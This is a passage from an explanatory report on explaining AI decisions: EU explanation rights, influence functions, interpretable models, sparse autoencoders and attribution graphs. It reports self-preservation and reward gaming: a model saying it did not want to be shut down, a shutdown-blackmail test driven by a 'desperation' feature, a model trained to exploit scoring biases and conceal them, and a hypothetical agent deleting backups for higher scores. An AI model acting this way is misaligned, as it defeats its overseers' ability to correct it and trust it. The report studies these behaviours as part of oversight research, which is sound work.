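| GDPR, Article 15 | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | In force, as the court interpreted it in 2025 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Applies since November 20, 2026 |
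| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of listed high-risk AI systems, with significant adverse effects | Applies on paper since August 2, 2026 |

The word "solely" in the first row excludes fewer decisions than it seems to. According to SmarterArticles, the EU court held in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if it plays a determining role in what the lender decides.

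The last row concerns Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The organization that used the system must provide the explanation. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change Article 86 or the date it takes effect.

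For now, however, the right applies to few systems, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Read literally, the exemption also covers Article 86, so a bank could keep using a 2026 scoring system for years without owing anyone an explanation under the AI Act. Its customers would have to rely on the other two laws.

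All three rights belong to the person a decision is about. If a bank refuses a loan on the advice of a general-purpose language model, its customer may have a right to an explanation of the refusal. These provisions don't give anyone a right to an explanation of the model itself, or of why an agent deleted a company's backup. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which have applied since August 2025 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The July 2026 amendments give the EU's AI Office a power closer to what an overseer needs. The office can order companies to explain the AI systems it supervises and give it access to them, including systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The law does not specify what counts as a good explanation.

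### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

The formula for finding counterfactuals works poorly on text, where a "small" change has no agreed measure and deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning. A language model can instead write an altered case itself, which a researcher can check by submitting it in a fresh conversation.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this check in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. When they asked for a counterfactual, the models usually produced one that flipped their answer but made far larger changes than necessary. When they asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little, so their answer stayed the same. In the loan example, a model might first answer that an income of 100,000 euros would have been enough, which is true but unhelpful. When asked for the smallest change, it might then give 31,000, an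 income at which it would still refuse the loan. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), also found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals.

These experiments predate the current frontier models, which may do better. The failure matters because the explanations were fluent and specific, and a user could not have noticed they were wrong without rerunning the model. An overseer can easily run this test on a single answer, but testing an agent's decision at step 2,900 of a long task would require rebuilding the files, messages and tools the agent had at that moment.

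### Which training examples produced an output

The most direct way to find out whether a training example mattered is to remove it and train the model again. With a million examples, that means a million training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the result without any retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) brought them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The influence of a training example *z* on the model's error on a test case *t* is

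*I*(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L* is the loss, a measure of the model's error on one example. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) shows how each weight affects the error on the training example, and therefore which way that example pushed the weights during training. ∇*L*(*t*) shows how each weight affects the error on the test case. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, is used to convert the gradient for *z* into the change in the weights that would result from counting *z* more heavily in training. If *I* is positive, that change would increase the error on *t*. Removing *z* from *n* examples changes that error by about −*I*/*n*.

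Take a model with one weight that predicts the same number of days late for every borrower, with half the squared error as its loss. The 100 borrowers in its training data averaged 3 days late, so it predicts 3. One of them was 13 days late, which gives a gradient of 3 − 13 = −10. A new borrower is 2 days late, which gives a gradient of 3 − 2 = 1. The Hessian is 1, so the late borrower's influence on the new borrower's loss is +10, and removing the late borrower should change that loss by −10/100 = −0.1. Retraining without the late borrower changes it by −0.096.

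Koh and Liang demonstrated this on a model that predicted which diabetes patients would return to the hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, leaving three readmissions among four children, and the model then wrongly predicted readmission for many children it had not seen. For one such mistake, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. An investigator would have known which records to repair without first suspecting that the problem concerned children.

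### Scaling up to language models

The influence function formula assumes that training has settled at the single best set of weights. Neural networks have no such point, and developers often stop training early. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found that for neural networks the formula poorly predicts the effect of retraining from scratch. It comes closer to predicting what happens if the finished network is adjusted to give an example less weight while staying near its current state. This is still informative, but most people believe they are estimating the effect of retraining.

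Size is the other obstacle. For a model with 52 billion weights, the Hessian would have nearly 3 × 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) managed a model of that size by approximating the Hessian layer by layer and examining only part of the training text. One test looked for the training passages that most influenced a model's answer that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, these passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, they concerned survival instincts and humanlike emotions in AIs. This difference, which could not be found from the prompt alone, suggests that larger models' answers depend on the meaning of the training text. However, it was not feasible to retrain a 52-billion-weight model without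 those passages to see whether the answer would change.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later tested the method on tasks where they knew which data should matter, and found that it did poorly in most settings. They blame the approximations, the uncertain end point of training, and the fact that a change in weights need not produce a matching change in behavior. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) came much closer to the true effect of removing data by calculating backward through the entire training run. They did so for image classifiers and fairly small language models, and the calculation has to be repeated for every output under study.

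OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches for matching text instead of estimating influence. It takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models, finds the longest stretches that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive and shows the documents they appear in (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It searches several trillion tokens in seconds. A user can see that a surprising "fact" came from a joke on a forum, or that a seemingly original line of verse was already in the training data.

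A match between a model's answer and a training document doesn't show that the document caused the answer, since the model might have written the same words without it. A document can also influence an answer without stating it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced facts stated by a model with eight billion weights through a collection of 160 billion tokens. Ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while their gradient method was better at finding passages that affected the model's prediction, and these were often different passages. A journalist checking a claim needs passages that state it, while an engineer deciding what to remove from the data needs those that affected the prediction.

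Both approaches require the training data. The OLMo project publishes its data, but the developers of frontier models do not, so an outside overseer of those models can't use either approach without the developer's help. The developer's own staff face a different problem, because Grosse and colleagues studied models that had learned only from existing text, whereas today's agents also learn from feedback on millions of their own attempts at tasks. If an agent learned to delete old backups because tidier servers earned it slightly higher scores, the cause would be spread across thousands of those attempts, and there may be no document for a search to find.

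## Models built to be understood

The methods in the last two sections explain a black-box model after it has been built. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) argues that this should be unnecessary for decisions such as bail, parole and credit, because a model that people can read will usually predict just as well. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has worked on such models for criminal justice, medicine and New York's power grid.

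### Three rules against 130 questions

Rudin's main example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 facts about a defendant, and its vendor keeps the formula secret. Against it Rudin sets a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. This is the whole model:

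1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first rule that fits a defendant determines the prediction. The model predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record, but not for a 19-year-old woman with the same record. Two prior offenses count against a 22-year-old but not a 24-year-old. Defendants can work this out without searching for counterfactuals, and can see what to object to. Being male counts against the youngest defendants, and the seriousness of the current charge doesn't count. COMPAS ignores the current charge too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

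*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, the 2017 paper that introduced CORELS, compares its rule lists with COMPAS on ten splits of the data, with a new list learned for each split. On average, the lists made correct predictions for 66.5% of unseen defendants and COMPAS for 66.0%, counting a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of arrest. The results varied by nearly two percentage points from split to split, so this difference is too small to show that either method is more accurate. Both produced more false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones.

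This comparison shows that a short public list can replace a long secret questionnaire, but people sometimes take more from it than that. It doesn't test whether a short list can match a complicated model that learned from data. Experts designed COMPAS, which is not a neural network, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if the vendor published it.

### Trees, points and curves

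CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The accuracy figures above use a λ of 0.005, which means an extra rule must correct at least half a percent of the training cases to be included. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them without checking them individually. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

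A sparse decision tree comes from the same kind of search, with size measured by the number of end points. Each branch point tests one input variable, and a person can follow the path that led to a prediction. Older programs such as CART, from 1984, added one test at a time without searching for the best tree overall. Rudin says such methods might use 200 conditions where five would do, and she thinks comparisons with them have given simple models an undeserved reputation for inaccuracy.

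A scoring system adds up a few whole-number points, much like the Finnish lender's table. Rudin describes one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. It adds one point for being 18 to 24 and subtracts one for being 40 or over. Its other three items are all about prior arrests. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

Points and straight lines are a poor fit for a variable like age, since the risk of rearrest falls through early adulthood and then levels off. A generalized additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results:

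score = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here β₀ is a starting value and each *f* is a curve that training fits to the data. Suppose the starting value is −1, the age curve gives +0.8 for a 22-year-old, and the prior-offense curve gives +0.6 for three offenses. The total is 0.4, which the standard conversion 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns into a 60% risk. If the age curve gives −0.5 for a 45-year-old, the same record yields a 29% risk. A person can read each variable's effect on the score from its curve, because that effect is the same whatever the other variables are. In the invented credit network from the first section, by contrast, the value of extra income depends on debt. Modelers who need such a joint effect can add a term for that pair of variables.

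People can understand a model and still draw wrong conclusions about the world from it. The best model in the suppressor example, *x*₁ − *x*₂, is very simple, but it can mislead readers in the same way as the attribution scores.

### Prototypes and concepts

People learn little from a curve for a single pixel, so readable image models need larger units. Rudin describes a prototype network for identifying birds. During training, it picks out patches of photographs that are typical of a species, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. Given a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the image resemble those patches, and scores each species by a weighted sum of the similarities. A person can see which part of the bird matched which prototype and how much each match counted. The network calculates its scores from these matches, whereas a heat map comes from a separate method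 applied afterward. However, the similarity measure comes from an ordinary neural network underneath, so a viewer can see that two throats scored as alike, but not whether color, shape or a blurred background made them so.

A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each concept on a predefined list is present, then predicts the answer from those estimates alone. For X-rays, the concepts might include a fracture line and swelling. *Chat-CBM* (2025) emphasizes that users can correct these estimates. A doctor who sees that the model has wrongly detected swelling can set that value to zero and get a new diagnosis.

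Labeling the concepts in the training data takes expert knowledge and a lot of work. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, study using language models to reduce this work, and build the uncertainty of those labels into training. Accuracy can also suffer, because the model loses any useful information that the concept list leaves out. *Chat-CBM* replaces the weighted sum in the second step with a language model that takes the concepts as words. This makes the system easier to interact with, but turns a readable step into a black box.

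### The case for using readable models

Rudin gives several reasons for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, besides her view that post hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful. A judge who knows something that isn't in the database can adjust a score sensibly only if she knows what the score already includes. Models that need many inputs are also more prone to data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires will contain an error. A company can also profit from a secret model whose errors harm prisoners.

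She suggests banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. She concedes that interpretable models take more computing, expertise and time to build.

Rudin's proposal depends on the availability of accurate, interpretable models, and she gives a general argument that they often exist. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses tell conflicting stories. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read.

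*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, a large set of models that perform about equally well is likely to include a simple one. One condition is that simple models can approximate the complicated ones, as a smooth curve can approximate a slightly wavier one. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) give a reason why this set is often large for tables of data on lending, health or crime. These outcomes are noisy, since two borrowers with identical files may behave differently. Noise leads analysts to choose simpler types of model, and a larger share of those models perform about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) relays a practical test for the size of the set. If several very different algorithms score about the same on the data, the set is probably large.

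The argument makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one for any particular problem. It also means that two models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about one loan applicant, so whoever chooses between them may decide whether that person gets a loan. Rudin sees this choice as useful freedom for experts, though a refused applicant might call it arbitrary.

### What readability costs in accuracy

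For tables of data, the evidence mostly supports Rudin. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and a team she belonged to won a prize with one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single decision tree about five questions deep can often match boosted trees, which combine many trees and are much harder to read. When Rudin's team worked on New York's power grid, the algorithms they tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Readable models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those improved accuracy more than any choice of algorithm did.

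Much of this evidence comes from Rudin and her collaborators, although FICO's organizers had expected the opposite result. Her claim also assumes that the columns of the table are already meaningful. For example, someone has to count prior offenses from police files before a three-rule list can use that number.

The evidence on the accuracy of image models is mixed. Rudin reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were based on, while the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) says strict concept bottlenecks often lose accuracy.

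Rudin's own theory gives little reason to expect simple models to match complex ones on text. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) separates noisy problems from those where the input determines the answer, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. It puts vision and language in the second group and accepts that very complicated neural networks dominate both. Her main reason for expecting a simple model to do just as well depends on noise, so it does not apply to either. This matters for oversight because the systems that are hardest to oversee are language models.

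### Language models with few connections

Removing most of a language model's connections can make it easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. Most of the models had eight layers, and all learned from Python code alone.

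The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single marks. A later component uses the first unit to locate the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The model could still do a task when the researchers froze everything outside that task's circuit at its average value, but performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit.

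Another circuit revealed a fault that nobody had been looking for. The model detects whether a list is inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied took a researcher about a day, and they had chosen those three because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has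 since found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues hope to use sparse models to study dense ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They suggest pairing a frontier model with a sparse model that covers one important kind of behavior, such as deception, because covering everything the frontier model does would cost too much.

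### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs applied the concept bottleneck at a much larger scale. In February 2026 it released a model with eight billion weights, which it described in *Steerling-8B* (2026) as the first inherently interpretable language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) published a full account in August, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

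In an ordinary language model, the final activation *h* goes straight to the step that scores every possible next word. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε

The part *k* is a weighted sum of labeled concepts, *u* is a weighted sum of concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is whatever remains. Because the scoring step is also a weighted sum, the score of a word *y* splits exactly as well:

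score(*y*) = *k*·*W*ᵧ + *u*·*W*ᵧ + ε·*W*ᵧ

where *W*ᵧ is the list of weights for that word. At most 32 labeled and 128 unlabeled concepts contribute to any one prediction. Users can also strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes.

The labels came from another language model, which tagged 44 million passages. Madsen and colleagues condensed the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad topics to tones such as sarcasm. In a blind test on a sample of concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words associated with each concept. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

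Steerling-8B also learned by filling in blanked-out words. This gives integrated gradients a natural baseline, because the model has seen blanks throughout its training.

On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, while six open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing in training, so the concepts may not explain the shortfall. To isolate the effect of the concepts, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing. The layer made the models slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. This is encouraging, but it is a projection from small models, and nobody has tried the design at frontier size. Steerling-8B is currently far behind frontier models, which write software and work for long stretches as agents. Before its final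 round of training, it solved 8.5% of the short programming exercises in a test called HumanEval.

The model is also only partly readable. The concept layer holds about 4% of its weights. The other 96% compute how strongly each concept applies, and they are as opaque as the weights of any other language model. If Steerling-8B recommends a drug, a user can see that a concept such as "cardiology" raised the score of the drug's name, but not how the network arrived at "cardiology". Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model.

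Even within the concept layer, the labels cover less than they seem to. Labeled and unlabeled concepts together account for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to a word's score. Removing ε would have raised that figure to 100%, but the developers kept ε because the model performed noticeably worse without it. A labeled concept may also encode more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to the score would be exact even though its label is misleading.

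Training can also blur the separation between the parts. Late in Steerling-8B's main training run, the overlap between labeled and unlabeled concepts began to rise sharply, and the developers had to change the training objective to reduce it. An overseer looking for a habit that the developers never intended may find that none of the 33,000 labels describes it. The habit could be spread across the unlabeled concepts, ε and the 96% of the weights that come before them, and finding it there would be as hard as in an ordinary network.

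## Taking a network apart into features and circuits

Guide Labs built named concepts into Steerling-8B, but the developers of frontier models do not do this. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behavior from its internal parts and their connections. Researchers look for features, which are activation patterns that stand for something a person can name, and for circuits, such as the one that closed quotation marks in Gao and colleagues' sparse models. Most of the field works on ordinary models, where it is not obvious what the parts are.

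### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

A network's units, usually called neurons, are the natural parts to study first. Researchers run many inputs through the network and note which ones make a neuron respond. Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things with no apparent connection. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from the 2010s, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

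The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many neurons. Suppose a network has to carry three features in an activation of only two numbers, and uses three directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Legal language | −0.5 | 0.87 |
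| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each of the activation's two numbers by the feature's corresponding number, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. A French novel produces the activation (1, 0), which reads as 1 for French and zero for the others. A French contract produces the sum of two directions, (0.5, 0.87), which reads as 0.5 for French, 0.5 for legal language and zero for code. Both features come through at half strength, an error the network can tolerate if they rarely occur together. But a researcher who watches only the activation's first number sees it rise for French and fall for both contracts and code, which is hard to interpret. With thousands of neurons, there is room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another.

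*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. For example, a network might have two neurons and only two features, one that raises both neurons' activations and another that raises the first's and lowers the second's. Each neuron responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features.

### Probes

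A linear probe looks for one chosen feature in the whole activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, describe the usual recipe. Researchers collect prompts with and without some property, run the model on all of them, and record the activation *a* at one layer on each prompt's last token. They then fit a weight for each number in the activation, so that

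probability of the property = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*))

is high for the first group and low for the second. The weights *w* form a direction, and the probe measures how far an activation points along it. Running a probe costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute the activation anyway.

Someone has to choose the property and label the examples, so a probe does not help an overseer who hasn't thought of the problem. The probe also learns whatever separates the two groups of examples, which may be a difference in formatting. An accurate probe shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it.

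### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder proposes features without labels. It is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a long list. Its encoder turns the activation *a* into feature strengths *f*, and its decoder turns those back into an approximation *â*:

- *f* = max(0, *Ea* + *b*)
- *â* = *Df* + *c*

The list *f* is usually much longer than *a*, but almost all of its entries are zero for any given activation. Each column of *D* is one feature's direction. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimize

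loss = |*a* − *â*|² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity term, penalizes the total strength of the features and so favors explaining each activation with few of them. Raising λ leads to fewer active features but a less accurate reconstruction. Developers also fix the length of *D*'s columns, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking *f* and enlarging *D*. If the method worked perfectly on the two-number example, it would recover the directions for French, legal language and code without anyone naming them first. People or another language model then label each feature by reading the passages on which it is strongest.

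The features do not always match the concepts people want. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". Using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found no feature that was active on all twelve. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one, leaving the general feature to cover something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

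An autoencoder describes one token at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, which is a practical problem for analysing long texts. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes averaging the activations over a whole conversational turn before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The strongest token-by-token features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a description 77% of the time. However, they were less specific. The judge could use them to pick the right turn out of ten in only 74% of cases, compared with 95% for token-by-token features.

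### When simple probes win

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on spotting prompts with harmful intent, which overseers need to do. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with a harmful request) and tested them on others. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

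A linear probe scored a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse. Combinations of about 20 features fitted the training data but did less well on new jailbreaks, the reverse of what the team had expected. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost information, since a probe also did worse on the reconstruction *â* than on the original *a*. The model may also represent harmful intent as a mixture of many things, in which case even a perfect list of features would not have a single entry for it.

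Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results on 113 datasets. Adding autoencoder features to a toolkit of five standard methods gave no meaningful gain on average, even with little training data, very uneven group sizes or wrong labels.

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the underlying features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. Autoencoders can even score well on untrained networks, a result covered in a later section with the tests of faithfulness.

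In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be weak at acting on known concepts, but argue that they are powerful for discovering unknown ones. The DeepMind experiment partly supports this. Early on, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data before training the final probe, so the autoencoder contributed to the success of the probe that outperformed it. Kantamneni and colleagues also found data flaws of this kind with simpler tools, such as reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest.

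### Changing an activation

Researchers test whether the model uses a feature by changing the feature and observing the output. They replace the activation *a* with *a* + *s* × *d*, where *d* is the feature's direction and *s* is positive to strengthen the feature and negative to weaken it.

Weakening a feature can have effects that contradict its label. The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a test in which a Claude model was asked for the color of grass. Two features that both seemed to stand for "green" were active. Weakening one changed the answer to "Red", but weakening the other had no effect. The second feature fed parts of the model that write color codes for web pages. When the question was about the code for green, weakening this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

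To test how well descriptions predict such effects, the researchers assembled ten groups of similar-looking features, each with one feature that changed the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each feature most, and improved to 0.355 when it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. A feature's label is therefore weak evidence of what it does.

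The difference matters in an audit. The same researchers studied several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5 using a test in which a model facing shutdown can blackmail the person responsible. The model usually recognized the test and refused. Only one of the features made it blackmail when strengthened. That feature's connections suggested a role in acting on desperation, while the others led to features for talking about it.

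Steering a model along a direction may produce honesty or desperation even if the model itself does not use that direction. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that, under realistic conditions, many different directions have effects that cannot be told apart by observing the model's behavior. Further assumptions or tests in several settings can narrow the set of candidate directions.

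### From Dallas to Austin

An attribution graph maps the steps by which a model got from a prompt to its next token. Anthropic researchers published the method in March 2025 and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Such a model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the blocks of neurons with a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation it receives, whereas a transcoder takes a block's input and predicts its output, so it can do the block's work. At layer *k* it computes features *f*ₖ from the input *x*ₖ, and the features of layers 1 to *m* jointly predict the output of block *m*:

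- *f*ₖ = *J*(*E*ₖ*x*ₖ)
- *ŷ*ₘ = *D*₁,ₘ*f*₁ + *D*₂,ₘ*f*₂ + … + *D*ₘ,ₘ*f*ₘ

*J* sets values below a learned threshold to zero. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a sparsity term, but here the penalty on each feature levels off as the feature activates more strongly. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

To draw a graph for one prompt, the researchers hold attention fixed at its values for that prompt and add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder got wrong. The influence of one feature on another is then the first feature's strength times the weight of the connection between them. A program removes the parts that matter least, typically cutting the number of nodes to a tenth while keeping about 80% of the behavior explained, and the researchers group the remaining features by hand.

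Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The graph shows these steps:

1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas.
2. Features for "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital.
3. The Texas features and the name-a-capital features together activate features that promote the word "Austin".
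4. Those features raise the score of "Austin". The Texas and name-a-capital features also raise it directly.

There is also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, as though the model had partly memorized the pair.

The researchers then tested the graph on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the name-a-capital features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the name-a-capital features, the model produced words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

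Other graphs revealed planning that the model's text did not show. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. The team found such planning in about half the poems they examined.

The researchers also studied a model that colleagues had trained to exploit known biases in the software that scores models' answers, and to keep quiet about it. A feature for those biases was active in all 100 short conversations, but in only one when they removed the conversational format. One of the model's habits was to add an extra verse about the task after a poem. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. This search was easier than most audits because the researchers knew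 what their colleagues had planted.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

The transcoder is an imperfect copy. For Haiku, its reconstruction error was 21.7%. On a smaller model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues ran the copy without any corrections, and it predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding those on which the model was wrong or very confident. Error nodes account for the differences between the copy and the original, but nobody can interpret them. In one representative graph for the smaller model, the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the output all the way back to the prompt.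 An overseer would most want a graph for unusual inputs, but when Haiku refused a request for malware in scrambled spelling, error nodes covered almost the whole request and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

Holding attention fixed also removes part of the explanation. When asked in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku correctly answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features on the letter B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a model may make something up because its "can't answer" features were inactive.

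The copy may also get the right result by a different route from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested transcoders on a small logical model whose workings were known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections, and the usual sparsity penalty encouraged this. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin may therefore be a real shortcut in Haiku or partly a product of the transcoder. The Sacramento experiment is better evidence for the two-step route because it changed the original model's output.

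Each graph explains a single token, and even after pruning it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. An agent's command to delete a backup takes a dozen tokens or more, and the agent may have made the decision hours earlier. According to Neuronpedia, a site for sharing interpretability tools, other groups have rebuilt the method for open models, but the models in its examples have only one to four billion weights. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has since moved away from trying to explain models completely.

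### More than one circuit

A network may contain several circuits that explain the same behavior equally well. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check separately for the case where only the first is 1 and the case where only the second is 1. A large enough network could contain parts that fit each account.

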